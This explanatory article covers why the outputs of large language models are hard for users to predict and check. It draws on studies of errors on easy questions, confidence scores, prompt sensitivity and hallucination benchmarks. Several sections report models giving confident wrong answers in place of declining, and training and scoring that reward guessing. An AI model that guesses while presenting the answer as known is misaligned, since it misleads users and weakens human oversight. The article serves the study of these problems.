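# Why the outputs of scaled language models are hard for users to predict, and what this means for human oversight

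## What it means for a language model's outputs to be predictable

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, instead of writing its rules by hand, until it can follow a question with an answer, or a description of software with working code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them in schools, hospitals, laboratories and offices. The models make mistakes, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one, so anyone who depends on them needs a way to tell which answers to trust. A model is more predictable to its user the better that person can tell, before or after seeing an output, whether the output is right.

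Predictability is different from accuracy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues recall in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) that early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183. Those failures were highly predictable, so nobody used the models for addition. Failures become harder to predict when a model is good enough to use but still fails occasionally.

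### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again with the longer text. It stops when it produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens.

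The model picks each token by a weighted random draw, called sampling. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers, and an early difference carries forward because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Lowering it favours the most likely tokens, while raising it spreads the probability more evenly. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. This should make its output repeatable, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how answers still vary in practice.

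These percentages describe which text is likely to come next, not how likely the finished statement is to be true. The basic loop has no separate step that checks whether the statement is true.

### Scaling up and shaping up

During pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token at each position in trillions of tokens of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to give the actual next token a higher probability. Scaling up means using more parameters, data and computation. OpenAI's GPT-3 models of 2020, for instance, ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

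Shaping up means changing a trained model so that it follows instructions and suits its users. Developers may fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, or reward it for outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check. For example, Meta released the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in a plain version and a chat version. Both had the same pre-training on 2 trillion tokens, but only the chat version was then shaped.

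Most progress in language models used to come from making them larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computation when the model is used, as in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Size alone therefore predicts how good a model is less well than it did in 2020.

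### Averages, single tasks and exact words

When people call language models predictable or unpredictable, they may be referring to average performance as models grow, success on a particular task, or the exact text a model will produce.

Average performance is the easiest to forecast. Researchers measure it by the loss, roughly how little probability the model assigns to the actual next token, averaged over a broad range of text. The loss follows a power law, L = αC^(−β), where L is the part of the loss that training can remove, C is the amount of computation, and α and β are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Every tenfold increase in C reduces L by the same proportion.

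*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of how this regularity can coexist with abrupt changes in specific abilities. Its example was three-digit addition in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The smooth loss curve did not show at what size the model would learn to add. Performance on one task can change abruptly while the overall loss changes smoothly because each task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, much as a day's weather is harder to forecast than a season's average.

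Later work suggests that such irregularity is common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. The details of the test also mattered, as performance on one common-sense quiz improved smoothly in one research group's set-up and erratically in another's. But some of the surprise came from crude forecasting. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of the model's accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual scaling curve. The models in that test had at most 12 billion parameters, so it is less clear how well the method would work on the largest ones.

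Even a perfect forecast of this kind would give only the model's average accuracy, because a "task" in these studies is a whole set of questions. A user who asks for 417 + 385 wants to know whether the model will get that sum right, and can't tell from knowing that it gets 80% of three-digit sums right.

The exact text of an output is the hardest thing to predict and usually the least necessary, since someone who could write out the answer beforehand would have little use for the model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a marketing speech. The client wants unexpected wording and needs to know only that the speech will follow the outline, offend nobody and persuade. Wording does matter when it contains a false claim. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant to say something offensive, it instead listed offensive things other AI systems had done, and got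 some of the facts wrong.

### Two models that are right nine times in ten

Suppose two models each get 90% of additions right, and a user has 1,000 sums to do. One model is length-limited and fails only on sums with numbers of more than 20 digits, which make up 100 of the 1,000. The other is erratic and fails on 100 sums at random.

With the length-limited model, the user can sort the sums beforehand, do the 100 long ones on a calculator and accept the other 900 answers without checking them, and no errors get through. The short sums form a safe operating region, which is a set of tasks that users can recognise in advance and on which errors are rare or people reliably catch them.

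The erratic model has no such region. If the user checks 100 of its answers at random, they will find about 10 of the errors and miss the other 90. To catch them all, they would have to check all 1,000 answers, and the model would then save them very little work. Running every sum twice and comparing the results would expose many errors if they occurred independently on each attempt, but that also means checking every answer. Errors are more likely in longer calculations. The erratic model gets ten additions in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), while the length-limited model completes the same chain without error as long as the numbers stay short.

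The erratic model's 90% accuracy holds for any large batch of sums. The length-limited model's 90% mostly reflects the mix of sums in the test, because the model scores 100% for a user who adds only short numbers and 0% for one who adds only long ones. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions.

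*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quantifies this difference. It defines a system's unpredictability as the average penalty of the best predictor that someone could build with a given amount of data and computation. Each predictor gives a probability p that the system will succeed on a task, and v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. One suitable penalty is the Brier score, (p − v)², for which 0 is perfect. A predictor that uses the length of the numbers scores 0 on the length-limited model. On the erratic model, the best predictor gives a probability of 0.9 every time, and its average score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

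On this definition, predictability depends on who is predicting. If the length-limited model failed on some obscure pattern of digits, a computer with enough test records might find the rule, but to the user the model would still seem to fail on a random tenth of cases. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One fails as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, and a passenger could learn either pattern. Predicting failures in two others requires knowing both how winding the road is and how thick the fog is, and no simple rule captures when the last two fail.

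There is some evidence that people use an AI better when they understand its faults. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study of game-playing AIs in which researchers had planted faults, such as not attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the AI better made better decisions about when to use it, and could work around such a fault by drawing the enemies out of that quadrant. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one. Because the researchers designed these faults to follow rules, the study does not show how often real systems have faults that users can learn.

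Users who misjudge where a model fails may over-rely on it, accepting its outputs more often than their accuracy warrants, or under-rely on it, accepting them less often than it warrants. A user who tries the erratic model on ten sums has a 35% chance of seeing ten correct answers, and may then stop checking. A user who abandons the length-limited model after seeing it get one long sum wrong loses 900 correct answers. Real models fall somewhere between the two adders. Zhou and colleagues found that errors become more likely as questions get harder for people, but still occur on easy questions.

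### Confidence scores

A confidence score might warn users that an answer could be wrong when they can't tell from the task. Many systems can attach such a score to an answer, for instance by stating a percentage, and the score can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

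Take 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and three ways of scoring them:

| Confidence scores | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score | Answers to check to catch all ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | Yes | 0.50 | 0.090 | 100 |
| 100% on 75 answers, all right; 60% on 25 answers, 15 of them right | Yes | 0.92 | 0.060 | 25 |
| 99% on the 90 right answers; 97% on the 10 wrong ones | No | 1.00 | 0.094 | 10 |

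As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a flat 90% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user find the errors. The scores of 99% and 97% separate right answers from wrong ones, but they are far too high on the wrong answers, and a user who took them at face value would accept everything. A user who had learned from past records to check anything below 98% would catch every error with ten checks. The Brier score combines calibration and separation, yet of the three cases it is worst for these scores, so a single summary figure can hide what an overseer most needs.

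Some discrimination between right and wrong answers can also come from the question alone. In a simulation, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a score that tracked each question's difficulty and ignored the answer. The score was perfectly calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would help someone decide which questions to hand over, but it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

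### What an overseer has to predict

Overseeing a deployed system means choosing which tasks to give it, checking its outputs, and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. None of this normally requires predicting the exact text.

To decide which tasks to give an AI, users must predict how it will perform before they see any output, based on features of the task that they can see. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the ideal as a mental model that tells users, for each possible input, whether to trust the AI. People build only a rough version of this model from limited experience. When an output takes effect immediately, their prediction may be the only protection they have. For example, passengers in a self-driving car want to know before they leave whether it can handle the fog.

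Prediction is easier at the checking stage because the overseer can use the output itself. An overseer who has time to read only 25 of 100 answers needs a confidence score that separates likely errors from correct answers, so that the errors fall among those 25. The overseer must then recognise an error on reading it, a skill that no confidence score provides. The importance of this check depends on how independently the system acts. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

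To decide when to stop a system, an overseer needs to know roughly how much harm a failure would do and what failure rate to expect. An average is useful for judging whether the system is failing more than expected. If the erratic adder got 20 of its next 100 sums wrong, a result that bad would happen by chance only about one time in 500, so the user would have good reason to suspect a change. Correcting the system then requires predicting the behavior of a model that nobody has used yet. A user who has learned that the model fails on sums of more than 20 digits cannot assume that the limit will be the same after the developer retrains it.

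## The 2024 study of 32 models: errors on easy questions and fewer non-answers

A language model would be easy to supervise if it got every easy question right, declined the questions it couldn't answer, and gave the same answer however a user worded the request. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models had come closer to this as developers scaled them up and shaped them with methods such as fine-tuning and human feedback. They compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 and found that the larger, more heavily shaped ones gave more right answers. But even the best of them failed on some easy questions, rarely declined to answer, and sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when the wording changed.

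### Models, questions and difficulty ratings

Ten of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA family and twelve to BLOOM, an open family from the BigScience research collaboration. They range from the smallest GPT-3 to two versions of GPT-4. Some are raw, meaning only pre-trained, and the rest are shaped up. Three sizes of LLaMA and six of BLOOM come in both forms with the same pre-training, so the researchers could separate the effect of shaping from that of size.

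Each model answered questions from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | What makes a question harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | More digits to carry |
| Anagram | Unscramble 3 to 20 letters into a word | 1,570 | More letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | A less well-known city |
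| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Higher difficulty ratings from people |
| Transforms | Rework information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | 730 | Longer text and more changes to it |

The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings, taken or adapted from textbooks, scientific papers, exams and the internet. They set the temperature to zero and collected about 4.2 million answers.

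To compare difficulty across benchmarks, the researchers surveyed people about how hard the questions looked and had them try to solve some. They then gave each question a score from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail it, based on people's own expectations. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling the 16 letters of "acknowledgements" scores 97. Users rely on such expectations when they choose which questions to give a model.

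Simple rules and text-matching patterns then sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response is one that gives no answer, such as a refusal, "I don't know" or irrelevant text. Most tests count both avoidant and incorrect responses as failures, but the difference matters to users, who can easily recognize a non-answer but may not notice that an answer is wrong.

### Failures on easy questions

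The models were less often correct on questions that people expected to be harder. This held for every combination of model and benchmark except BLOOM on addition problems. A user can therefore use how hard a question looks to roughly estimate how likely a model is to answer it correctly.

Even if difficulty predicts how often a model succeeds, the model may have no safe operating region, meaning a range of difficulty where it makes no errors. Suppose a model gets 95% of the easiest questions right, 85% of the next group, and so on down to 5% of the hardest. Difficulty predicts its success rate perfectly, but one in twenty of its answers to the easiest questions is wrong, and the user can't tell which. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured how close each model comes to getting every question right up to some level of difficulty and every question wrong beyond it. The length-limited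 adder, which fails only on long numbers, would get a perfect score.

Real models' accuracy was far from a step function of difficulty, and scaling up and shaping up did not clearly bring it closer to one. Even at the lowest difficulty level, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct on any benchmark, after a correction for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. This mismatch between the questions people find hard and the questions a model gets wrong is called difficulty discordance. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions of low to medium difficulty, which it answered almost perfectly.

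"Easy" is relative in some of these results. The paper's three example questions from the locality benchmark all score above 91, including one about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto. Some failures at the easy end of that benchmark may be on questions that most people would also get wrong. This doesn't explain why GPT models also failed on short anagrams, which people expect to do well on.

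Zhou and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from developers' goals. A benchmark score rises by the same amount whether a model learns to answer an easy question or a hard one, and larger training collections tend to include more difficult material. If they are right, discordance results from how developers built these models, and language models might not always have it.

### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

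Non-answers fell sharply between the smallest raw GPT-3 and the shaped-up text-davinci-003, rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. Wrong answers replaced many of them. The LLaMA family changed in the same direction, but less. In the paired models, the shaped-up versions gave far fewer non-answers than the raw ones and many more wrong answers. Larger raw models also gave fewer non-answers than smaller ones, so they gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

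The researchers track this with the ratio i/(a + i), where i is the number of incorrect answers and a the number of avoidant ones. It measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of none. Here are three invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | i/(a + i) | Share of answers given that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
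| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.25 | 50% |
| B | 60 | 2 | 38 | 0.95 | 61% |
| C | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 90% |

Model B is three times as accurate as model A but gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. Users get 60 clear signs that they need to look elsewhere from A, but only two from B. Model C has the worst ratio of the three, although it makes the fewest errors and most people would choose it. A rising ratio is therefore a problem only if the number of wrong answers also stays high, as it did in the 2024 study, where incorrect answers did not become rarer with scale.

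A high ratio would matter less if models avoided the hardest questions. Zhou and colleagues found only a few weak signs that they did, for instance in the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely rose faster than errors, so there was no level of difficulty at which wrong answers became unlikely.

Much of the early models' avoidance was text that nobody could read as an answer, because a raw model continues a passage and may never answer the question, so it isn't evidence that these models could recognize their limits. The shaped-up models avoided less often, but their non-answers were more likely to be statements like "I don't know". Users lost a visible sign of failure, which had protected them even though it was accidental. Developers also had reasons to remove it, because irrelevant text is useless and common training and scoring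 methods reward a guess over a non-answer.

### How much the wording matters

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answer when a user words the same request differently. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a model fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when the user types "3913 + 92 =". To measure this, they estimated how likely a correct answer is to stay correct under another wording, and how likely an answer that is not correct is to stay that way. They then averaged the two probabilities and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100.

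For example, suppose a model answers one question correctly in 12 of the 15 wordings and another in 3 of the 15. A randomly chosen correct answer then has a 68% chance of staying correct under another wording, and an answer that is not correct has the same chance of staying not correct. The stability score is 36. A model that answered the first question correctly in all 15 wordings and the second in none would have the same overall accuracy, 50%, but a stability score of 100.

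Shaped-up models were less sensitive to the wording of a question than raw ones. Some raw models could answer easy questions only under carefully chosen wordings, so part of the improvement is that users no longer have to find the right wording to use abilities the models already had. But wording still affected some results at every level of difficulty. Some wordings worked better than others on hard questions but worse on easy ones, which could mislead a user who tested a wording on a few hard examples and then used it for everything.

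Other researchers have argued that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. A strict program may look for "(B)" and mark "the second option" as wrong, so a new prompt wording that changes only the style of an answer can make a correct answer look wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt wordings each, and compared conventional automatic grading with grading by another language model. On one science benchmark, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under conventional grading ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model graded the answers, the standard deviation was about half a point.

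This is a serious objection to older measurements based on crude grading. It is weaker against Zhou and colleagues, who wrote their scoring rules for the answers these models gave and report that the rules were very accurate. Hua and colleagues themselves found that, on a mathematics benchmark with well-designed rules, grading by those rules gave results as stable as grading by a language model.

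A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 80 right under one wording and questions 21 to 100 right under another. It scores 80% both times, yet 40 of the 100 answers have switched between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues asked people to check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right, and on a set of graduate-level science questions the share was 48%. Most of the swings in average scores may be an artefact of grading, but the wording of a single question can still affect whether a user gets a right answer.

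Newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, lost about as much accuracy as openly available models when the researchers changed individual words or added context. It handled padding around the prompt fairly well. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still treats sensitivity as an unsolved problem, though some of its evidence is old. Its most striking figure, a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wordings, comes from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model of 2023, which scored 9% with the worst wording. Rabanser and colleagues have applied the rewording test to AI agents.

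### Whether people catch the errors

In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people a question with a model's response and asked them to label the response correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct, and the researchers looked for difficulty levels at which people rarely made it.

Zhou and colleagues found such a region only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to check, since anyone can redo a short sum or compare a word with the given letters. In the other three benchmarks, checking an answer takes knowledge that participants may have lacked or effort they may not have made. Participants could tell when a question was hard, but they did not reject more answers as difficulty rose, even though more of the answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance.

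Futurism reported that participants misjudged the answers 10% to 40% of the time. With the invented models A and B, a user who misses 40% of wrong answers would accept 8 of A's 20 errors and about 15 of B's 38. A user who misses 10% would accept 2 of A's and about 4 of B's. Either way, a user of B, the newer model, ends up with about twice as many false beliefs, but also three times as many correct answers.

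The researchers recruited participants online, and most were not experts. A chemist checking chemistry answers would presumably do better, so the error rates don't apply to professionals working in their own field. They are more relevant to the many people who ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that "relying on human oversight for these systems is a hazard", especially where the truth is critical. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that laypeople are a poor final check on answers that are hard to verify.

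### Simple puzzles and exam questions in 2025

The 2024 study left out reasoning models and models that use external tools. This is a large gap, because a model that can call a calculator can easily add 100-digit numbers. In an online addendum, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from four models they had not been able to include, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The o1-preview model unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned the letters "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the two reasoning models worked for a minute or two and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. These are hand-picked cases from 2024, so they show that such failures occurred but not how often.

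A more systematic test came from Google DeepMind in August 2025. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

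The researchers also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams, while the logic stayed the same. If a model fails the trivial puzzle but solves the rewritten one, it can do the reasoning, and the likely cause of the failure is the resemblance to the famous original. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models:

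| Model | 97 originals | 97 trivial versions | Subset of 64: originals | Subset of 64: trivial | Subset of 64: trivial, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Across the full set, every model did worse on the trivial puzzles than on the originals, though the gap was much smaller for o3 than for GPT-4o. Every model also improved when the setting changed. The written answers supported the same explanation: 22 of o1's 97 solutions to trivial puzzles were wrong and followed the solution to the original almost exactly. Even when o1 got the trivial chameleon puzzle right, it worked through the original's proof instead of pairing off the two colours.

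The evidence for o3 is mixed. It lost 13 percentage points on the full set but none on the subset, and the two sets of scores are inconsistent. Its 87.6% on the originals means 85 right answers out of 97, while 73% on the subset means about 47 out of 64. That would leave 38 right answers for the remaining 33 puzzles. People graded the full set, whereas the subset consists of puzzles that a program can grade, so either the grading or the answers must have differed. The drop for older models is too large for this discrepancy to explain, but it is less certain that o3 still had the problem.

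Malek and colleagues also gave models tasks that are simple but tedious, such as working out which of four assignments of true and false makes a logical formula true. The o1 model was right at least 98% of the time on shallow formulas, but only 35% to 43% of the time on formulas with up to 12 levels of nesting, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Users can anticipate these failures more easily because they can see that a formula is long. Errors on the trivial puzzles are harder to anticipate, since the user would need to know that the question resembles a famous one and that the resemblance makes an error more likely.

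In May 2025, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, compared models with human exam candidates. Their benchmark, LogiEval, has 6,235 questions from tests such as the LSAT, which American law schools use for admissions. Seven reasoning models each got about 80% right. The researchers report that models solved some questions that most people fail and failed others of medium difficulty:

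| People who answered correctly | Models' success |
|---|---|
| 18% | 6 of 7 |
| 31% | 0 of 7 |
| 41% | 7 of 7 |
| 63% | 0 of 7 |
| 85% | 7 of 7 |

Each row rests on only seven answers, apparently one from each of the seven models to the same question. Among thousands of questions, a few odd ones are bound to turn up. The table shows that there are questions most people get right and every model gets wrong, but it cannot show whether human difficulty is a poor guide to model errors overall.

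LogiEval's other result rests on broader evidence. Liu and colleagues selected 1,617 questions that a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got wrong in most of three attempts. Google's larger Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 38% on these questions, compared with 81% on the whole benchmark. Errors that look erratic to a person may therefore be fairly predictable to someone who can first run the question through another model, but few users do this.

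All of these tests predate the models of late 2026. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey from February, describes reasoning failures in seemingly simple situations and under minor changes of wording, but much of the literature it reviews also predates those models, and many of its examples involve GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini. The newest models in the puzzle test, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in the first half of 2025, so these results don't show how often current models fail on easy puzzles.

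### Human difficulty as a guide in 2026

Two studies from 2026 support the more hopeful part of the 2024 result, that people have some idea of where models will fail. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments all came from papers published after March 2025, and the researchers switched off web search so that models couldn't look up the results. Models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right 14% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts.

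The experts were much better than the models at telling which of their own predictions to trust. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' ratings of their own confidence, and of each question's difficulty and feasibility, had little connection with whether they were right. But Sehwag and colleagues found that the models were more accurate on questions the experts had rated more feasible. An expert's rating can therefore be a better guide to whether a model is right than the model's own rating, even if the expert knows nothing about language models.

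This is of limited use to an ordinary user. The researchers matched experts to questions in their own specialities, and three quarters of the experts held doctorates. The questions were also so hard that the study reveals little about failures on easy ones. It confirms that models do worse on questions people find harder, as they did in 2024, but it doesn't show whether errors become rare at any level of difficulty.

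*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people and 46 models on everyday questions instead. They chose between two ways to complete each short scenario. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer". People averaged 71% correct across all the scenarios. The model whose answers best matched theirs, Google's gemma-4-12b, averaged 61%. Its scores across types of question correlated with people's at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

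Errors that a model shares with people may help an outsider forecast its success rate while making it harder for its users to catch mistakes. Users can expect a model to make the same errors they do only if they know where they go wrong themselves. Studdiford and Lupyan showed people in a second group the questions they had got wrong, and these people tended to repeat the same errors and even justified them. Someone who believes that the soup gets warmer will accept the same answer from a model.

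The match between the models' answers and people's was also weaker for the best models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 87% and 90%, well above the human average. They made fewer errors, but a person's own sense of which questions are tricky was less useful for predicting the errors that remained. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though the pattern fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 improved more on hard questions than on easy ones.

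### Models that decline to answer

Avoidance has changed more clearly since 2024. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that is nearly the same as i/(a + i). It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, and differs only in that the denominator also includes partial answers. The benchmark contains difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software.

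*AA-Omniscience*, published by Artificial Analysis in November 2025, found that some of the most accurate models still guessed most of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed least often, at just under 30%, while the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about three times as high. All but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. These results repeated the pattern of the 2024 study, but with large differences between developers.

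In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at 4%, which means that when they don't give the right answer, they nearly always decline rather than answer wrongly. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two years are not strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Strong models can evidently be made to decline. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the 2024 study, had suggested that chatbots do this by answering "I don't know" once a question passes a certain level of difficulty.

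Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the benchmark, gets 79% of the questions right at its highest setting. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and 9 questions without a full answer. Its hallucination rate, the share of those 21 questions that it answered wrongly, is therefore roughly 57%. Yet 79 of every 91 answers it gives are right. A model can get a low rate by refusing almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%.

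Which of these models is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels out one right answer, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first. In a hospital, where a single wrong dose could do more harm than many correct ones do good, a model that declines more often could be the better choice. Artificial Analysis breaks its scores down by subject, not by how hard people find each question, so readers can't tell from them whether models now decline more often as questions get harder, which the models of 2024 mostly failed to do.

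## Why models guess: OpenAI's 2025 analysis of hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out to explain where such statements come from and why models so often make them instead of admitting that they don't know. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. In their opening example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

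"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a pre-trained model will make some false statements even if all its training data is true. It also argues that these false statements persist because the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

### False statements from true text

Real training text contains errors, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues set these errors aside by assuming that every training statement is true. A model could then avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to every question, or by reciting training documents word for word. Pre-training favours neither, because it pushes a model to match the probabilities of text in general, including true statements that are missing from its training sample.

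The proof links writing statements to judging them. Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true, and appear as often as people write them, while the other half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

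Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of possible true statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead the model to write false statements. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, it gives that statement a low probability. When δ is small, the model writes such low-probability statements about as often as people do. But almost all the low-probability statements it could write are false, so most of the ones it does write are false too.

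Suppose real text mentions 100 people's birthdays equally often, and the training text includes only 80 of them. There are 36,400 possible false statements, 364 for each person. A model that matches real text gives each of the 80 birthdays in its training text a probability of 1%. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 1% evenly over 365 dates, which puts each statement about them just below the threshold. Used as a sorter, the model therefore rejects 20 true statements, which make up 10% of the pile. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 100/36,400, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model names a date for one of these 20 people a fifth of the time, and only 1 in 365 of those dates is right.

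Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would lower its loss, so training would make that change. A base model (one that has only been pre-trained) that never made a false statement would have to be badly calibrated in this sense. Calibration has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the field, since it concerns the probabilities of pieces of text at a single threshold, not the confidence a model states to a user.

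A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts a training set lacks. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the sample grows. With a million training statements, the correction is nearly 12 percentage points, which leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 8%, but with ten billion it is under 0.2 points.

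This bound applies to facts with no pattern behind them. Spelling and bracket matching follow rules, and OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), says that such errors disappear as models grow. Models can also fail where a pattern exists but they represent it badly. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three each time. One likely reason is that it reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

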